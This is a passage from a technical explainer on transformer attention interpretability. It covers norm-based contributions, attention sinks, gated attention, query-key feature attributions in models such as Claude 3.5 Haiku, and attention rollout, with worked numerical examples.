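where $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ for token $w$. Say the difference between the columns for "canteen" and "bed" is (0.6, 0.8). Then "hungry" adds 0.5 in favour of "canteen", and the start token adds 0.07. Now say the difference for "he" and "she" is (0.8, −0.6). The contribution from "hungry" is at right angles to it and has no direct effect at all on that choice, while the tiny contribution from the start token shifts it by −0.05. Later layers also read these vectors and transform them, so a full account of the effect has to follow them through the whole model.

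### Norm-based analysis

Early studies of attention mostly looked at weights alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the norm of the contribution instead:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

This is the norm of $c_{ij}$, with an added constant $b_V$ that some models include in the value. They applied it to BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. BERT's input contains a separator token after each passage, and many of the model's heads put large weights on this token and on punctuation. Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a head does this when it has nothing useful to collect, but the weights couldn't show whether the head in fact collected little.

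The norms supported that suggestion. In 992 passages from Wikipedia, the separator, full stops and commas received large weights but generally made small contributions. For the separator, weight and projected norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the projected value tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter projected values. Rarer words tend to have longer ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas attention weights hardly varied with frequency. Connectives such as "so" and "but" are very common, so in BERT a large weight on a connective may overstate how much it contributes to the head's output.

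In a German-to-English translation model, the norms also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did. For each English word, the researchers picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest norm and compared the pairs with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with norms. A standard word-alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4 percent.

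A norm still leaves out direction, as the "he" and "she" case shows. It also misses cancellation. If one head adds (0.5, 0) and another adds (−0.5, 0), each contribution has a norm of 0.5 but the layer adds nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues dealt with this within a layer by summing over heads before taking the norm:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{h} \alpha_{ij}^{h} f^{h}(x_j) \Big\rVert$$

That gives 0 in this case. It doesn't catch cancellation between contributions from different positions, or between layers.

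A large contribution also doesn't reveal its purpose. In the translation model, the layer with the largest average contributions was the best one for matching German words to the English word the model had just read. For matching them to the word the model was about to write, the same layer gave an error rate of 83.0 percent, compared with 41.4 percent for the best layer.

Weights can even contain detail that has no effect on the head's output. Suppose a head's value vectors have 128 dimensions and the text has 1,000 tokens, so the last token has 1,000 attention weights. A small change to those weights leaves the output exactly the same if it satisfies 129 linear equations, 128 to keep the weighted average of the value vectors fixed and one to keep the weights' total at 1. The weights can therefore change in at least 871 independent ways without changing the output. A probe trained on the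 attention pattern can use this detail, but later parts of the model can't.

### Why a head's attention has to go somewhere

BERT's separator is an example of an *attention sink*, a position that receives a large share of attention from many queries regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of sinks. In decoder-only language models, the sink is usually the first token, and sometimes a word with little meaning or a delimiter such as a full stop.

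*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as a sink head if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention, averaged over the positions of a 64-token text. Spreading attention evenly would give the first token about 0.07. On ordinary text, 99 percent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77 percent of those in the older GPT2-XL were sink heads. On random sequences of tokens, 91 percent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B were still sink heads.

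However, the figure for LLaMA3-8B dropped to zero when the input was one token repeated 64 times. Every position then has the same value vector, so the weighted average is the same whatever the weights. All positions, including the first, therefore have identical states through every layer.

In GPT-2, the first token's identity hardly affects how much attention it receives. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that tokens in the second half of a text put 56.3 percent of their attention on the first position, averaged over most of the layers. When they set the first token's embedding to zero and kept only its position vector, the share was 56.1 percent.

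The usual explanation for attention sinks starts from the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even where nothing in the text is relevant to what the head does. If the head spread its attention evenly at such a position, it would add an average of everything before that position, which is mostly noise. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks protect models from this over-mixing, in which repeated averaging blends the information from different positions.

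### Sinks that do nothing

A sink lets a head add almost nothing if its projected value is close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that, once attention is concentrated enough, a small value is the only way to get a small output. Suppose the sink $s$ receives a weight of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the head's output $o_i$ has a norm of at most $\delta$, and no projected value is longer than $V_{\max}$. The sink's contribution is the output minus the contributions of all the other positions, which together have a norm of at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. Therefore

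$$(1-\varepsilon)\, \lVert f_s \rVert \le \delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert f_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 5$, the sink's projected value has a norm of at most 0.67. As $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink to zero, this norm must also shrink to zero. Researchers call such a sink a *no-operation* or *no-op* sink, after the processor instruction that does nothing.

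Language models have sinks like this. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that the start token's value vectors in Llama 3.1-8B were much shorter on average than those of other tokens. *SinkRouter* (2026), a method for faster text generation, also relies on the first token's value norm staying close to zero across the layers. A head that puts most of its weight on that token therefore hardly changes the residual stream.

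The values at the first position are small even though the residual stream there is far larger than elsewhere. Most of its size comes from a few enormous numbers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain that normalization divides the vector by its length, which makes everything except those few numbers negligible. Their ratios to one another are nearly fixed, so the result is almost the same vector for any token. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced these huge numbers when placed first. The value matrix only has to map this one vector close to zero to make the first position a sink, where the head can place attention with almost no effect on its output.

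A head can use the sink on some inputs and not on others. Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on sequences of characters. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, but after any of three "trigger" characters the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token, which had the shortest projected value, everywhere else. The researchers call the head *active* at triggers and *dormant* elsewhere. Similarly, they found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that was active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles.

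Guo and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in training. A short value makes the start token a harmless place for unneeded attention, and the more unneeded attention goes there, the more training shortens that value. They observed the same dynamics in the training of OLMo-7B, an open language model.

Even so, the weight on a no-op sink matters because it determines how much weight is left for everything else. In the example at the start of this section, the start token contributes a vector with a norm of only 0.09. But if we block attention to it before the softmax, "hungry" gets all of the weight, and the norm of the head's output rises from 0.57 to 5. Removing the edge therefore has a large effect, although a norm-based map would show it as unimportant because the vector that comes through it is almost zero.

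### Sinks that broadcast

If most positions put nearly all their weight on a sink whose value vector has ordinary length, they all receive nearly the same vector. Fesser and colleagues call this *broadcasting*. The attention pattern can look exactly like that of a no-op sink, with one bright vertical stripe, so they propose two measurements that use more than the pattern.

One is the sink's value norm relative to those of other tokens. The other is the rank of the *update*, the matrix $O$ with the head's output for each position as its rows. If every position attends almost entirely to the sink, then

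$$O \approx A_s f_s$$

where $A_s$ is the sink's column of the attention pattern and $f_s$ is its projected value, a row vector. Every row is then a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank 1. With a projected value of (3, 4), weights of 0.90 and 0.95 would add (2.70, 3.60) and (2.85, 3.80), which differ only in length. Real updates are never exactly of rank 1, so Fesser and colleagues use the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. A value close to 1 means that one direction dominates. A near-zero value norm thus points to a no-op sink, and an ordinary norm together with a stable rank near 1 points to broadcasting.

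They first checked the measurements on small models trained for tasks that require one behaviour or the other. When a head had to return nothing for some tokens and copy the rest, it learned a sink with a value vector near zero. When a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one chosen token to every position, one layer learned a sink with value vectors as long as any other token's, and that layer's update had a stable rank of about 1.

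The pretrained models Fesser and colleagues tested were vision transformers, which process images cut into patches. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value norms below a fifth of the usual size. Another group, in deeper layers, had ordinary norms and updates of roughly rank 1. Interventions confirmed that the two groups work differently, since setting the value to zero changed little at a no-op sink but a lot at a broadcast sink. Removing attention to the sink was disruptive in both cases, which matches the arithmetic above for the no-op sink.

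Replacing a broadcast sink's value with the corresponding value from another image made much less difference than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. These sinks therefore seem to add mostly the same vector for every image and to carry little information about the image.

The evidence for broadcasting in language models is weaker. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied the attention outputs of a Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters on passages of 512 tokens. The pattern across positions that accounted for the most variation in a layer's output often lined up with the sinks' attention columns, far more than a random pattern would. This fits the low-rank structure expected from broadcasting, but a no-op sink could produce something similar. When the sink's weight goes up, the other tokens' contributions to the head's output shrink, so the output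 varies with the sink column even if the sink adds nothing.

The causal mask also limits what information a sink in a decoder-only model could broadcast. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the rest of the text. It can send later positions only a constant or information about its own identity. In a vision transformer, by contrast, a patch can attend to the whole image and pass on information from any part of it.

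A full stop or newline could in principle summarise the sentence before it. But Sun and colleagues found that when such delimiters become sinks, they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers and end up with nearly the same normalized vector as the first token. A later head attending to them would then get little information about the sentence. A large weight on a full stop therefore doesn't show whether that position carries such information, since it may be a good relay in one model and an almost empty sink in another.

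### Gated attention

If models learn sinks because a head has no other way to add nothing, then giving it one should make them disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's mixed values by a *gate* before the output matrix:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big( \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) \odot \sigma(x_i W_g) \Big) W_O$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each number in $x_i W_g$, where $W_g$ is a learned matrix, into a gate value between 0 and 1. When the gate values are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing no matter where it attends.

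In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and in one layer it fell from 83 to 4 percent. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also fell from 6.03 to 5.76. The average gate value was only 0.12, so the gates were blocking most of what the heads had collected.

Other versions of the gate show which property matters:

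| Gate | Attention on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, depends on the current position | 4.8% |
| Same gate values for all heads | 30.1% |
| On the values, before mixing | 29.7% |
| Does not depend on the input | 36.4% |
| Cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The last row is especially good evidence for the no-op explanation. That gate has the same inputs and nearly the same form as the successful one, but it can't shut a head off, and the sink stayed. The rows in between show that to remove the sink, a gate must be able to shut off each head separately, and at some positions but not others.

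Sun and colleagues got similar results with a 7-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch. The share of sink heads fell from 46.0 to 4.5 percent with a gate that depended on the current state, but stayed above 40 percent with gates that were fixed or depended only on position. Very small models may behave differently. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin did not reproduce the effect in models of about 1 million parameters (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

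Gating may also leave broadcast sinks in place, or encourage them. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with Qiu and colleagues' gate, the number of no-op sinks per image fell from 0.25 to zero, but the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Whether this happens in language models is an open question. The fall from 46.7 to 4.8 percent covers only the first token, so it would not reveal a sink that had moved to another token.

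### Reading patterns across architectures

Some large models already use gated attention. Kim and colleagues give Qwen3-Next as an example, and Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 has the gate in its softmax layers.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss solves the problem another way, which Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, describes as adding a phantom token with a value of exactly zero. Each head $h$ has a learned number $b_h$ that serves as the phantom's score:

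$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights on real tokens now add up to less than 1. In the first worked example, the weights at "so" were 0.07, 0.62 and 0.31. With $b_h = 2$ they would be 0.04, 0.29 and 0.14, and the phantom would get the remaining 0.53. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid for each score, so the weights did not have to add up to a fixed total. With this change, sinks did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

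The sign that a head is doing nothing therefore depends on the architecture:

| Attention | Total weight on real tokens | Sign that a head adds almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 1 | Most weight on a position with a short value |
| Softmax with a phantom token | Less than 1 | Low total weight |
| Gated softmax | 1 | Gate values near 0, which the pattern doesn't show |
| Sigmoid without normalization | Not fixed | All weights near 0 |

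Two heads can do exactly the same thing with very different patterns. Suppose a standard head puts 0.90 on a start token with a value of zero, 0.08 on "hungry" and 0.02 on "Bob". A gated head puts 0.80 on "hungry" and 0.20 on "Bob", and all of its gate values are 0.1. If their projected values are the same, both add 0.08 times the one for "hungry" and 0.02 times the one for "Bob". Anyone comparing the patterns would conclude that the gated head draws ten times as much from "hungry". To compare such heads fairly, a researcher has to include the gate in the contribution:

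$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, \big(v_j \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)\big)\, W_O$$

A common shortcut for standard heads is to delete the sink's column and rescale the other weights so they add up to 1. This makes the pattern easier to see but creates the same problem. A dormant head with 0.97 on the sink, 0.02 on "hungry" and 0.01 on "Bob" would appear to put two thirds of its attention on "hungry".

Deleting the sink's column also removes information. In the Llama 2 head that was active on code and dormant on Wikipedia, a probe could probably distinguish the two kinds of text using only the weight on the sink, even though the sink passes on no information about either. Similarly, a probe for discourse relations could do well by detecting which heads are active after "so" and which after "but", even without any large weight between the two clauses.

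## Why a head attends where it does

Suppose a head puts a large weight on "hungry" when it updates "so". It might do this because hunger is a reason to act, because "hungry" is an adjective, or because the word is close by. Only the first explanation involves discourse, but the entry in the attention pattern would be the same in all three cases.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say the core remaining problem in understanding attention is explaining why a head attends where it does. In their example, a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options and copying its letter. The copying is simple, and the interesting logic is in choosing the option. An analysis that takes the attention pattern as given can therefore show only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B".

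### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Attention scores are easier to explain than attention weights because their formula, $s_{ij} = x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} / \sqrt{d_h}$, contains no softmax. If we write $x_i$ and $x_j$ as sums of parts, the score becomes a sum over pairs of parts, one from each position.

Kamath and colleagues took the parts from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions *features* and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. One might be active on first names, another on titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". In symbols,

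$$x_i = \sum_p r_{i,p}\, \varphi_p + \beta + e_i$$

where $\varphi_p$ is the direction of feature $p$, $r_{i,p}$ is how active it is at position $i$, $\beta$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Substituting this for both positions gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_p \sum_q r_{i,p}\, r_{j,q}\; \varphi_p W_{QK}\, \varphi_q^{\top} \; + \; \text{terms with } \beta \text{ or } e$$

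Each term is the part of the score that comes from pairing feature $p$ at the query position with feature $q$ at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call this expansion a *QK attribution* and list its terms by size.

The three-token example from the first section is small enough to expand in full. Let feature A be the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0, 1). Then "Bob" has only A, "hungry" has only B, and "so" has both. With the $W_{QK}$ of that example, an A–A pair adds −1 to the product of query and key, a B–B pair adds 2, and mixed pairs add nothing. For the query at "so":

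| Key position | A–A term | B–B term | Query · key | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.07 |
| hungry | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| so | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

The head attends to "hungry" because both positions have feature B, and it mostly ignores "Bob" because both have feature A.

### The multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model's answer, "B", depended on a fairly small group of heads that attended from the end of the prompt to option B. In these heads, a query feature for when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question interacted with a key feature for "correct answer". The query-side bias also interacted with this key feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to pick one.

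To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on the key side at the tokens of option B, and in further runs they also added them to the tokens of option A or option C. The model's answer changed with the features, as expected. It remained partly unclear how the model works out that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but much of the input from other tokens was in the error term.

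Several pairs of features often contribute independently to an attention edge, so giving a single reason for it will usually oversimplify. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off at "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". "Mary" features at the query matched "token after 'Mary'" features at the key. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the query matched the same kind of features at the key. Pairs that mixed the two kinds of match contributed little.

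### From scores to weights

A QK attribution explains a score, but a head's output depends on the weights, and those depend on all the scores in the row. For two key positions $j$ and $m$,

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{im})$$

A term that adds the same amount to every score therefore has no effect on the pattern, however large it is. In the table above, B–B is the largest term at both "hungry" and "so", but it cancels when we compare the two. "Hungry" gets twice the weight of "so" entirely because of the A–A term at "so". But when we compare "hungry" with "Bob", B–B accounts for most of the difference. The explanation for why the head attended to "hungry" therefore depends on which token we compare it with.

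Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory terms that determined where the head attended. A head could also follow a rule such as "attend to a connective if there is one, and otherwise to the last verb" just by giving connectives higher scores than verbs. Analyzing one edge at a time would miss this rule.

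### When the token is not the reason

People usually interpret attention patterns by looking at the two words that an attention weight connects. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads in more detail, and one of its examples shows that those words can be very misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

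The largest term in the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a". The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that attended from "a" to that word and found one, in an earlier layer, whose OV circuit writes exactly these Zambia features.

This is *K-composition*, in which one head's output becomes part of another head's key. If $i$ is "Ivory", $j$ is "a" and $m$ is "chikumbuso", and we ignore normalization and everything between the two heads, the later head's score includes the term

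$$\frac{a^{\text{early}}_{jm}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; x_i\, W^{\text{late}}_{QK} \left(x_m W^{\text{early}}_{OV}\right)^{\top}$$

The later head's pattern has an edge from "Ivory" to "a", but this part of the score compares "Ivory" with "chikumbuso".

When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, and the median was 0.27 with the other 51 African countries. The head therefore attends to "a" much less when the two places match. But 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight.

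Luger and colleagues tested the same head on 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that they are all in one country, although one isn't. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Picking a city at random would give 20 percent. They also compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the averages. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.47, and was unrelated to those of foreign cities (0.01). In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the query and key matrices reverse the relationship.

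On ordinary text, the head behaves much less consistently. Some high-attention examples don't involve places at all, and others involve several places from one region with no odd one out. The researchers think they have found part of what the head does with places.

Punctuation can be as misleading as the word "a". In a poem, another head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The line break held at least the sound of the word before it, unlike the delimiters that serve as sinks, which hold almost no information.

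### One head, several reasons

A single head can also attend for different reasons. Earlier research described an early-layer head in the same model as measuring the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to an earlier one. Luger and colleagues found that this head also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the second part of a year to the first. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776".

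These behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and together they covered most of the examples the researchers looked at. But the feature pairs didn't fully predict what the head would do. Judging by the attributions for individual years, the head seemed to handle all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year in the same prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

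A head may also have a single function that is broader than its label. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions and found that none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. On other texts, such as dialogues and sentiment classification, it attended to whatever the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. The features for "relevant" differed between kinds of text and were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single behaviour, though they could not state it precisely enough to test.

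Both cases matter for anyone who trains a probe on attention patterns. If one head's weight between two clauses predicts a causal relation, the head may respond to the causal relation itself or to something that often accompanies it in the training examples. On other texts, the same head may respond to something else.

### Information in the choice itself

The features at two positions determine an attention weight, and the weight determines how much the head copies. The choice of where to attend can also convey information. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) found a head whose output contained information about a token it barely attended to.

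Researchers trained a small transformer, with two layers of four heads each, to add three-digit numbers. To find out what an internal vector encodes, they trained a second network to generate inputs that produce nearly the same vector. The vector encodes only what those inputs have in common.

One head in the first layer collects the tens digits at the equals sign, because the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens add up to 10 or more. On one input, the head attended almost entirely to the tens digit of the second number, an 8. The inputs that gave nearly the same output all had an 8 in one of the tens places, as expected. But the other tens digit was also always at least 4, which guarantees a carry.

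This information can't have come through the vector at the 8, because in the first layer no attention has taken place yet and that vector contains only the digit and its position. Huang and colleagues then wrote inputs by hand in which the other digit was smaller than 4, and both the head's attention pattern and its output changed. On the original input, the *absence* of attention to the other digit had shown that that digit was large.

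A softmax over two invented scores can reproduce this. Suppose the 8 always scores 3, and the other digit scores 6 if it is small and 0 if it is large. Suppose also that the 8 has the value vector $v$ and every other digit has a zero value vector, so the head can't copy anything from those digits.

| Other digit | Its score | Weight on it | Weight on the 8 | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 $v$ |
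| 2 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 $v$ |

The other digit affects the output only through its key, which determines how much attention weight it takes from the 8. Replacing a 7 with a 2 removes almost the whole output, even though the 7 has a weight of only 0.05 and contributes nothing. Neither the weight nor the norm of the contribution shows this effect.

Small changes to the score would not reveal this either. The derivative of the weight on the 8 with respect to the other digit's score is minus the product of the two weights, here −0.045. At that rate, raising the score from 0 to 6 would lower the weight on the 8 by 0.27, but the weight actually falls by 0.91.

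Huang and colleagues' model is tiny, and it isn't known how common such inference is in large models. But Kamath and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it to answer yes or no to the statement that the colour of a banana is yellow. One set of heads, which they called *concordance heads*, attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched. Another set, the *discordance heads*, did so when they didn't. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the one given, as they had expected.

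The concordance and discordance heads can attend to the same token, and whether the answer is yes or no depends on which set does. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted attention to "banana" from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

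These cases are a good reason to probe attention patterns, because the weights can directly show the outcome of a comparison between two positions and might also show a relation between two clauses. They also suggest giving a probe the full rows of several heads, since the weight between the equals sign and the other digit is close to zero.

### Low-dimensional signals in queries and keys

QK attribution requires a trained autoencoder, and its explanations are only as good as the features the autoencoder finds. Another approach starts from the head's own matrix. Any matrix has a *singular value decomposition*, which for $W_{QK}$ gives

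$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i u_k)(x_j v_k)$$

where the $u_k$ are column vectors at right angles to one another, as are the $v_k$, and each $\sigma_k$ is a positive number. Each $k$ is a channel that compares one direction at the query position with one direction at the key position. A head has at most $d_h$ channels, often 64 or 128, however wide the residual stream is.

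Several results suggest that single channels are often meaningful, though nothing guarantees this. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reports that, in some heads of GPT-2, the channels correlate with features of words that matter for a task about names. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that a few channels account for most of a head's preference for one token over others when relevant features are present. This concentration in a few channels develops during training and disappears if the directions are rotated at random. The channels that matter most are often among those with the smallest $\sigma_k$, so keeping only the channels with the largest $\sigma_k$ can miss them.

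Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used the channels to look for the cause of a particular attention edge. They searched for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to the token. The content of the subspace is the *signal*. To make the problem manageable, they replaced the softmax weight with a linear measure of how strongly a head attends to one token relative to the average of the others.

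*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by using the actual softmax weight. Each candidate signal is now what one earlier component writes along one channel. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on the weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that wrote the signals, working back through the model.

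Their main test was a standard task in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". In Gemma-2 2B, the older method traced the answer through an average of 7,086 links between components, and the new one through 215. Most of the signals used a single channel. Removing a signal lowers the attention weight by construction, so that drop doesn't show that the answer depends on the signal. The researchers therefore also deleted signals while the model was running, which often affected its performance on the task even though it barely changed the residual stream.

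The researchers had a language model describe each signal based on the texts where it was strongest, then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. By this test, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, compared with 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three.

### Isolating a chosen feature

Franco and colleagues start from an attention edge and look for its cause. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property and look for the part of the queries and keys that encodes it. They collect pairs of queries and keys in which the property matches, and pairs in which it doesn't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. With queries and keys as row vectors, they compute

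$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q^{\top} k \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q^{\top} k \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Suppose the first number in every query and key is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is always 3. If both categories are equally common, then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

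The constant contributes most to the dot product, but it cancels, leaving only the direction for the category. In a real head, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions and shows how many are needed to represent the property.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on single heads they had trained to match items on two hidden variables. It recovered the right number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold them. When the head had too few, it represented the variables in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them.

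They then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, in which some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of the five categories they tested, such as fruits and vehicles, needed only one direction. They swapped the parts of two items' keys that lie in the five-dimensional subspace spanned by these directions, and left the rest of each key unchanged. Much of the attention moved from the item in the requested category to the other item, far more than when they swapped a random subspace of the same size. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads must also use other information.

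In another test, a prompt listed which object was in which box and asked for the box with the jam. A head can find that box by the word "jam" or by the object's place in the list. The subspace for order usually had 2 or 3 dimensions, and the one for the word had 9 or 10. Swapping either one moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split each score into a part due to order, a part due to the word and a remainder. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the word part favoured another. Such mistakes are easy to miss in the weights after the softmax.

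The same method could be applied to discourse by contrasting pairs of clauses that are causally related with pairs that aren't. Keeping everything else the same would be hard, since changing the relation usually means changing the words. Researchers also have to decide in advance which property to look for, and the model may not draw the same distinctions. In the heads that Lee and colleagues trained themselves, a variable they had defined as having several dimensions often turned out to be several independent features.

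## Tracing a token's influence through many layers

A head in the first layer that attends to "hungry" reads the embedding of that word. A head in layer 20 that attends to the same position reads a vector to which 19 layers have added their outputs, including whatever earlier heads copied there from "Bob" and "is". Its attention weight therefore applies to this mixture, not to the word "hungry" alone. To measure a token's influence on a prediction, we have to follow its information through all the layers in between.

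In each layer, information can stay where it is or move forward by any number of positions. A route across $L$ layers and a distance of $d$ positions is therefore a list of $L$ steps, each zero or more, that add up to $d$. The number of such lists is

$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

In "Bob is hungry, so", counting the comma as a token, "hungry" is two places before "so". A model with three layers then has $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ routes between them. Three go straight to "so", each using a different layer. The other three stop at the comma and differ in which two layers they use to move. A model with 32 layers has 1,121,099,408 routes between tokens 10 places apart, ignoring the choice of heads. If each layer has 32 heads, every step forward can go through any of them.

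Nobody can inspect a billion routes one by one, so researchers have developed ways to add them up or pick out the important ones. Most of the methods below use a single ordinary run of the model, so they are fast but don't directly test what would happen if a token were different.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that need only the attention patterns. *Attention rollout* treats each weight as the share of information that passes along an edge. It multiplies the shares along each route and adds up the products over all routes, which is exactly what matrix multiplication does. Let $W^l$ be the average of the heads' patterns in layer $l$. The residual connection also carries each position's own vector upward, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$:

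$$A^l = \tfrac{1}{2} W^l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^L A^{L-1} \cdots A^1$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives each input token's share at position $i$ after the last layer. Abnar and Zuidema study a single head by multiplying its pattern by the rollout of the layers below it.

Here is the calculation for "Bob", "hungry" and "so" in a model with two layers and these invented patterns:

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

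Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

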